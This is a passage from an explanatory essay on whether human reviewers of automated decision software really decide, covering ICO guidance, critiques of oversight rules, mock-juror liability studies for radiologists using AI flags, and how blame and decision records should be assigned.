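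Whether a person really decides depends largely on what they do with the software's output. In one of the ICO's examples, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, but a manager makes the decision to issue a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes hospital software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The triage is an automated decision if nobody meaningfully reviews the result before it determines who waits.

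A decision that fails the test can still be lawful. UK organisations may generally make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter for health data. A hospital would need the patient's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract that requires the decision or a law that requires or authorises it. A hospital that overestimates its staff's involvement could therefore break the law without knowing it.

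### Employers who thought their managers were deciding

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their recruitment software only supported decisions. They required managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people by hand. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

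In the ICO's case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but studies the green candidates, opens some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button for each.

One person using the same software on the same afternoon can therefore make a real decision about one candidate and none about another. In effect, the manager in the case study has turned the dashboard into a filter workflow. Training records and access rights are also weak evidence of a real decision, because the manager had authority, information and correct instructions but didn't use them for the people who most needed a second opinion.

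The ICO doesn't say how many employers or decisions its finding is based on, so we can't tell how common the problem is. It cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% said they fully automated rejections. Recruiters may also take less care than doctors, who meet their patients and answer to a professional regulator. But there is no reason to think the pattern is unique to recruitment.

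The law is in force, but the ICO's interpretation could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft under consultation that will inform a statutory code of practice. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials have discretion to overrule the software, and some require that officials' involvement be meaningful.

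1. Governments permit the use of risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. That condition protects the public only if the person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Research shows that people generally cannot do this reliably. They defer to wrong advice, overrule good advice and may introduce biases of their own.
4. The policies therefore fail to provide the protection they promise.
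5. The promise still reassures people, so agencies adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have to justify or abandon, and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Green concludes that oversight rules legitimise faulty tools without making review effective. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review that justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

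The third step doesn't hold for all flagging software. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with the software than without it, and clinicians using TREWS confirmed correct alerts far more often than false ones. These reviewers were experts with their own evidence to consult, and their tools flagged particular cases for attention. Green was concerned mainly with officials who use risk scores in courts, policing and welfare, where people may not learn for years, if ever, whether a score was right. The heart-sound experiment suggests that doctors do no better than those officials when they get no feedback and can't easily check the answer.

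A defender of oversight could also object that imperfect review is better than none. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people and reviewers correct 300 of the refusals. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the oversight rule has helped 300 people. If the agency adopted the algorithm only because it could promise human review, the rule has helped cause the other 700 refusals. The disagreement is therefore largely about what agencies would do without such rules.

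The fifth step is therefore crucial, but it has the least direct evidence. Experiments can show that reviewers miss errors, but not that a legislature would have banned a tool if it had known this. To establish that, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without oversight rules, or find records showing that the promise of review persuaded officials to go ahead. The ICO did find that employers use the presence of a reviewer to argue that stricter rules don't apply to them, which is a form of the same problem.

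Human review can also have value apart from accuracy. A person who has lost a benefit may want someone to hear about circumstances the software didn't account for. Green's argument doesn't refute this reason for review, but the reason applies better to appeals than to the routine approval of thousands of outputs, where the reviewer never meets the person affected.

The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) accepts much of Green's diagnosis. It rejects several assumptions, including that automation doesn't influence human judgment and that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system. It recommends improving oversight through enough time for review, fair working conditions, training, audits and sampling. These measures may be enough for a hospital that can measure the results, but they are a weaker answer for an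 agency that can't find out which decisions were wrong.

Green's remedy has limits too. The FDA demanded evidence before it approved the first software for marking mammograms, yet the marks did little good in ordinary practice. Evidence gathered before adoption can't show how people will work with a tool after years of routine use, so an agency would also need to keep checking after adoption.

### Evidence that review happened

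Several kinds of record could help a regulator or court decide whether a reviewer really took part.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training certificates | The reviewer had authority and instructions | Whether the reviewer used them |
| Time spent on each item | Some items closed too quickly for anyone to have read them | Whether longer reviews were careful |
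| Share of outputs rejected | The reviewer sometimes disagreed | Whether the reviewer rejected the right ones |
| Planted wrong outputs | How often the reviewer caught errors | Whether real errors are harder to spot |

Timing is the easiest of these tests to apply. Suppose a log shows that a reviewer closed 960 cases in an eight-hour shift, or one every 30 seconds. If reading a file properly takes two minutes, the reviewer could have read at most 240, so at least 720 cases had no meaningful review, whatever the policy required. But a reviewer who closes 200 cases in the same shift may have read every file or may have left each one open while doing something else.

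The legal definitions differ on whether good results matter. Under the ICO's draft, involvement is meaningful if a trained person with authority considers the relevant facts and can change the outcome. The *TechDispatch* defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. The heart-sound participants could arguably pass the ICO's test, since they listened to each recording and were free to disagree. They would fail the *TechDispatch* test once the software began to deteriorate, because they became less accurate than they were without it.

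Applying a strict results test to a single case would be unfair to the reviewer, because a careful person can still be wrong. The test is better suited to judging an employer over many cases. An employer that claims its staff are a safeguard could reasonably be required to show how many wrong outputs they catch, just as the maker of a medical device has to show how many bleeds its software detects. None of the US, EU or UK rules described here requires this of employers.

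## Who is blamed when the user and the software disagree

How data protection law applies to a decision depends on whether a person took part in it, but after an injury, a court considers whether that person was careless. If the software flagged the problem and the person dismissed the flag, the flag can become evidence against them.

### How mock jurors judged a missed brain bleed

Few negligence cases over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers use invented ones. The psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist missed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions, which differed in whether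 the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned what share of its unflagged scans have a bleed | About 33% |
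| AI flagged the bleed | Nearly 75% |

At most about 270 jurors read each version, so the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly 75% is too large for that. A correct flag from the AI clearly counted against the radiologist. When the AI also missed the abnormality, this did little to excuse the radiologist unless jurors knew the AI's error rate.

Part of this penalty is reasonable. A flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again, so missing the bleed anyway is a worse lapse. How much worse depends on how often the flags are right. If nine in ten are false, a flag is a weak reason to doubt one's reading, but jurors who don't know this may think it was conclusive. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that people who knew the error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. He suspects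 that people otherwise overestimate AI's accuracy.

That explanation fits less well when the AI missed the bleed too. In that case, the AI's low error rate might help the radiologist because a bleed that accurate software missed was probably hard to see.

Lawyers would also need to tell jurors what share of flags are false at the radiologist's own hospital. That share depends on how common bleeds are among the hospital's scans, so a figure from another hospital could make a careful radiologist look reckless.

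Hindsight makes the radiologist's defence harder still. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors rarely excuse a miss once someone points out the abnormality and they can see it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so jurors may also see the software's mark.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

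Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects jurors' decisions. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants acting as jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice.

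The second figure is close to the result for a radiologist who used no AI. Jurors evidently gave credit for an independent first judgment, the technique behind the German safety net. But the second reading hadn't helped this patient, and in the heart-sound experiment, recording a judgment first did not improve accuracy. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect itself in court without improving its diagnoses. Bernstein also expects double reading to take radiologists longer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that the legal benefit might come only from giving an opinion before seeing the AI's, because the two versions differed in both the order and the number of readings.

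In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues studied treatment advice rather than flags. They repeated an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had run with 2,000 US adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They added German participants because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US courts commonly leave the question to a jury.

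Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her physician chose a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The physician had either followed or rejected an AI's advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

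| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

US adults rated the physician about 0.4 points lower when the AI had disagreed, whichever dose the physician chose. Among German physicians, the drop was clear only for a non-standard dose, and among German adults only for a standard one. Participants rated a single story rather than deciding a case, and every average was above the middle of the scale. Still, the physicians who might advise a German court seem at least as influenced by the AI's opinion as potential US jurors.

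### How the penalty could change decisions

Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI, because a disagreement that proves wrong "will be used against you". The radiologist's caution then leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

If a radiologist believes 1,000 flags are false but 20 are correct, dismissing them all spares 980 patients a needless follow-up and leaves 20 bleeds undiagnosed. If all 20 patients sued and juries decided as in the first experiment, the radiologist would lose about 15 cases, compared with 10 if the software had missed those bleeds too. Accepting all 1,000 flags would avoid these lawsuits. Courts would not hear about the other 980 patients, because nobody sues over a false flag that a radiologist rightly dismissed.

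Doctors using TREWS dismissed many alerts for patients who did have sepsis, and some pressure to take alerts seriously might have helped those patients. But fear of a lawsuit gives a radiologist the same reason to accept a flag from a poor tool as from a good one, unless the radiologist expects jurors to learn how good the tool is.

No experiment described here shows that radiologists accept more flags because of legal risk. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an interview study in Britain's National Health Service, suggests that worry about this risk can fade. Some radiologists were wary at first of disagreeing with software that prioritised chest X-rays, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and came to think that it didn't change their liability.

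Employers can also influence decisions by how they divide responsibility. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a language model, and could revise their answer if the two disagreed. Those told that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in a control group. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's side were right 49.6% of the time, though that drop could be due to chance. A fourth group, reminded of responsibility when they disagreed with the model, was right 71.7% of the time.

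The equal-responsibility and reminder groups revised their diagnoses about equally often, so the reminders seem to have helped physicians choose which diagnoses to revise. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the result needs repeating. Reminders may also lose their effect over months, as alerts do. The full-responsibility statement failed, which matches the cockpit experiment in which making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect.

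### When blaming the user is fair

Legal blame can fall on a reviewer who had little chance of deciding well. The argument that this is unfair runs as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a decision only if they could have made a better one.
2. To make a better decision about a flag, a reviewer needs to know what the flag means, and needs time to examine the evidence, the skill to judge it and real authority to disagree.
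3. If one of these is missing through no fault of the reviewer's, blaming the reviewer is unfair.
4. The blame then belongs to whoever should have provided what was missing, if there is such a person.

Philosophers and safety researchers list similar conditions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a list by Sterz and colleagues that requires an adequate understanding of the system, self-control, the power to intervene and the right intentions. Accidents show where the four conditions in the argument need qualifying.

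Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made the 1979 accident much worse by shutting off backup pumps. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument showed the water level directly, and the tank from which they had to infer it stayed full. Ignorance is a good excuse here because the operators could hardly have known better, but it would be a poor excuse for a reviewer who had skipped the training on what a flag means.

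The need for time is harder to apply to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her, and it warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. No one could have reacted to that warning. But lack of time is a weak excuse for the driver, because her job was to watch the road and she had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone.

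Uber still bears responsibility even though the driver was inattentive. For 19 minutes, the company had given her nothing to do but watch. Its software also disabled the car's original safety features, which Elish says would probably have stopped the car in time. Criminal liability nevertheless fell on the driver.

Professionals cannot easily be excused for lacking skill, because other people depend on them to have it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose, which put the aircraft into a stall. The standard remedy for a stall is to lower the nose. All 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, so their manual skills may have been weak through no fault of their own, but the passengers were still entitled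 to competent pilots.

A professional owes the public competence, and an employer owes the professional enough practice to maintain it. A radiologist shouldn't escape a patient's claim by saying that years of using software had weakened their skills, but they could fairly ask the hospital to share the blame.

Workers' written authority can be weak in practice, as it was for the California pipeline controllers, whose supervisors helped them look for reasons to restart. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance worker had left a valve closed after a test, and it later emerged that managers had told workers to cut corners on such tests. Managers who give an instruction like that share the blame. It reduces the worker's blame but doesn't necessarily remove it, since the worker may have been able to refuse.

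The argument is therefore sound if we treat its conditions as matters of degree. It applies more to blame and punishment than to accountability. A driver who had no time to brake can still be asked what she saw, and her answer may show that someone else was at fault.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

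The way regulators certify a product can create a moral crumple zone even when no one is looking for a scapegoat. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the only failure under the certification rules is the pilot's. The instructions for flagging software can have the same effect. If the maker says that its product must not be used to rule out a bleed, a bleed that the software misses is consistent with the instructions, and formally the only error is the radiologist's.

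Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the press reported the accidents after months of investigation, whereas the public usually hears about the operator's mistake first.

Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so it can't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. The mock-juror experiments don't show it either, because the software's maker wasn't a defendant and jurors could only decide for or against the radiologist.

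### The responsibility gap and shared responsibility

A different worry is that nobody deserves the blame. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while in use. Its maker can no longer predict what it will do and its operator doesn't control it, so neither can fairly be held responsible for the result. One of his examples is an adaptive lift that makes an executive wait half an hour and miss a business meeting, at considerable financial cost.

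Matthias also considers software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. In a footnote, he dismisses the "trivial solution" of having an expert check each diagnosis, because anyone who had such an expert wouldn't need the machine. That isn't true in general, since software has helped experts find more cancers in breast screening. But his point holds where people want a filter because nobody has time to inspect everything.

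The responsibility gap is probably narrower for most flagging software than for the lift in Matthias's example. A hospital can measure how many bleeds its software misses at a given threshold, though nobody can predict which ones. Whoever chose the threshold knowingly accepted that rate of misses and can be asked to justify it.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range of replies to Matthias. At one end, fatalists think nothing can close the responsibility gap, and at the other, deflationists think existing institutions can deal with it. Other writers redefine what responsibility requires. For example, some ask who must correct a fault in future, and others hold people responsible for a machine's acts on the grounds that they are morally entangled with it.

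Another reply is that people and AI systems act together. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which draws on the philosopher Sven Nyholm, compares this to a bank robbery in which an adult played the managing role and is therefore ultimately accountable, even though others took part. On this view, a hospital that buys the software, sets its threshold and assigns its reviewers plays the managing role. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a related view that people and algorithms share responsibility, but also reports the objection that punishing software is pointless because software can't suffer. Compensation, at least, has to come from people and organisations.

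Even when responsibility is shared, a court must decide how much each party should pay. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had worked for several employers, and nobody could show whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made employers pay in proportion to the exposure each had caused. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of those employers. Proportionate shares are fairer between companies, but the victim doesn't receive the full amount if one of the companies no longer exists.

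### A trivial sign-off and real involvement

Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to distinguish between different ways of placing a human "in the loop". They treat the software as a machine that can pause to ask a person a question and then continue with the answer. Here *x* is the input, such as a scan, and *f* is the person, who answers a question *q* with *f*(*q*).

- In **trivial monitoring**, the software produces a result *g*(*x*) that doesn't depend on the person, who can only let it through or stop it.
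- In **endpoint action**, the software works out one question, *q*(*x*), and the person's answer, *f*(*q*(*x*)), is the result.
- In **involved interaction**, the software asks more than one question that matters, and later questions can depend on earlier answers.

A question matters only if different answers can lead to different results. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. They classify a driver who can only accept or reject one route as monitoring trivially, one who picks from several routes as taking endpoint action, and one who helps settle the destination, timing and stops as involved.

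Flagging software can fit any of these types. If it drafts a report that a doctor may only send or block, the doctor is a trivial monitor. A radiologist who decides what a flagged scan shows takes endpoint action. The German safety net is a simple case of involved interaction, because the software shows its alert only after the radiologist has judged the examination clear. In a filter workflow, no person is in the loop for unflagged items.

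The classification describes only what a person could change. A reviewer who always agrees with the software has the formal power of endpoint action but adds nothing. Chiodo and colleagues say this happened with SCHUFA's credit scores, where banks could make their own decision but nearly always followed a low score. Only evidence of the reviewer's behaviour, such as their response to planted errors, can reveal whether they are simply agreeing with the software.

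"Trivial" is also misleading when the decision that matters is whether to stop. A pipeline controller who can only stop the pumps cannot influence the leak calculation, but stopping them promptly could prevent most of a spill. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a system can be crucial to safety.

One recommendation is for users to interact more with the software, since each question it asks reveals something about how it is reaching its result. But this makes responsibility harder to trace. If a radiologist answers one question at the end, we can see how the answer affected the result. After twenty exchanges, we may have a complete transcript and still not know which answer led to the error.

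Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. An investigator could rerun the software with one answer changed and see whether the result differs. But the rerun might raise new questions, and nobody can be sure how the person would have answered them.

### What a vendor's disclaimer changes

Many vendors state that their product only supports decisions and that the user makes the final one. The legal effect of this statement depends on who sues whom and on what grounds.

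In a negligence claim, the disclaimer mostly restates what US courts already assume. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US malpractice law holds physicians to the standard of care whether or not they used AI, although hospitals can also be liable. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the juror studies, told AJMC that software companies typically face little risk of liability, which leaves practitioners "holding the bag". *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* described courts in 2020 as reluctant to hold developers liable, because the clinician makes the final decision.

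A vendor could still be negligent despite a disclaimer, for example if it knew of a serious fault and concealed it. In practice, a patient would find this hard to prove. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that the cause of an error is hard to establish when nobody can see how the software reached its output. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* adds that there is little precedent for holding the organisations behind language models liable, partly because many of these models tell users to consult a professional.

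A contract between a vendor and a hospital can settle which of them pays for a claim. For example, the hospital might agree to reimburse the vendor for any damages that arise from a clinician's decision. The patient didn't sign the contract and generally isn't bound by it. Sheppard expects software companies to get better at protecting themselves from liability, so a hospital should read these terms before it tells its radiologists that they are responsible for every decision.

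Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, a maker can't use a contractual disclaimer to exclude its liability to an injured person. Its liability to that person also doesn't shrink because someone else, such as a radiologist, made a mistake too. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that a claim against a radiologist, by contrast, requires fault as well as harm and a causal link. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through the national laws that put it into effect.

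Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A missed bleed doesn't by itself make it defective, because nobody can expect software with a published sensitivity of 90% to find every bleed. The maker's instructions help determine what people may expect, so a warning not to rely on unflagged scans still has some legal value. But how people can reasonably be expected to use the product also matters, so a patient could argue that the maker should have foreseen that busy radiologists would relax when they saw no flag.

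Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What a decision record should hold

Courts and employers can assign blame fairly only if they know what the reviewer faced at the time. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* lists questions that a physician's notes should answer, including whether the physician considered the AI's output, whether and why they overrode it, and whether they reasoned independently. The answers help defend the physician but leave out most of what the hospital and vendor controlled. A fuller record would cover every condition that must be met to blame someone fairly.

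| What to record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The scan and the flag as the reviewer saw them, with the software's version and threshold | What the reviewer could have known |
| The tool's recent error rates at that hospital | How much weight the flag deserved |
| When the flag arrived, when the reviewer opened it and how many cases were waiting | Whether there was enough time |
| The reviewer's training and recent practice without the software | Whether the reviewer had the skill, and who should have maintained it |
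| Targets, instructions and any advice from a supervisor | Whether the reviewer was free to disagree |
| The reviewer's first judgment, final determination and reason | Whether the reviewer made an independent judgment |

The software can record most of each review automatically, so the reviewer needs to add only a judgment and a short reason. The reviewer must add these before anyone knows the outcome, because a reason written after a lawsuit begins is worth much less. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm AI advice before it enters a patient's record, and that disagreeing should be easy. If overriding the software requires a paragraph and accepting its advice requires one click, tired reviewers will be more likely to accept.

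Hospitals should also keep records of flags that reviewers rightly dismissed. In the example of the 1,000 flags, a jury that sees only one missed bleed may think the radiologist ignored an obvious warning. The full record would show that 98% of the dismissals were correct, although the jury would still have to decide whether the radiologist had looked carefully at this scan.

Suppose a radiologist dismissed a correct flag on a clearly visible bleed. If the record shows two cases waiting and a scan that stayed open for eight seconds, the radiologist bears most of the blame. If it shows 60 cases waiting and a target of one every 30 seconds, the hospital bears much of it. If it also shows that an update had tripled the number of false flags without notice to users, the vendor is partly to blame too.

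Detailed records can do harm if employers use them only to find fault with reviewers. Staff who expect this will write reasons meant to protect themselves, much as doctors typed single letters to get past prescribing alerts. A hospital could reduce the problem by letting reviewers see the same records, including the data on queues and targets, and use them in their own defence.
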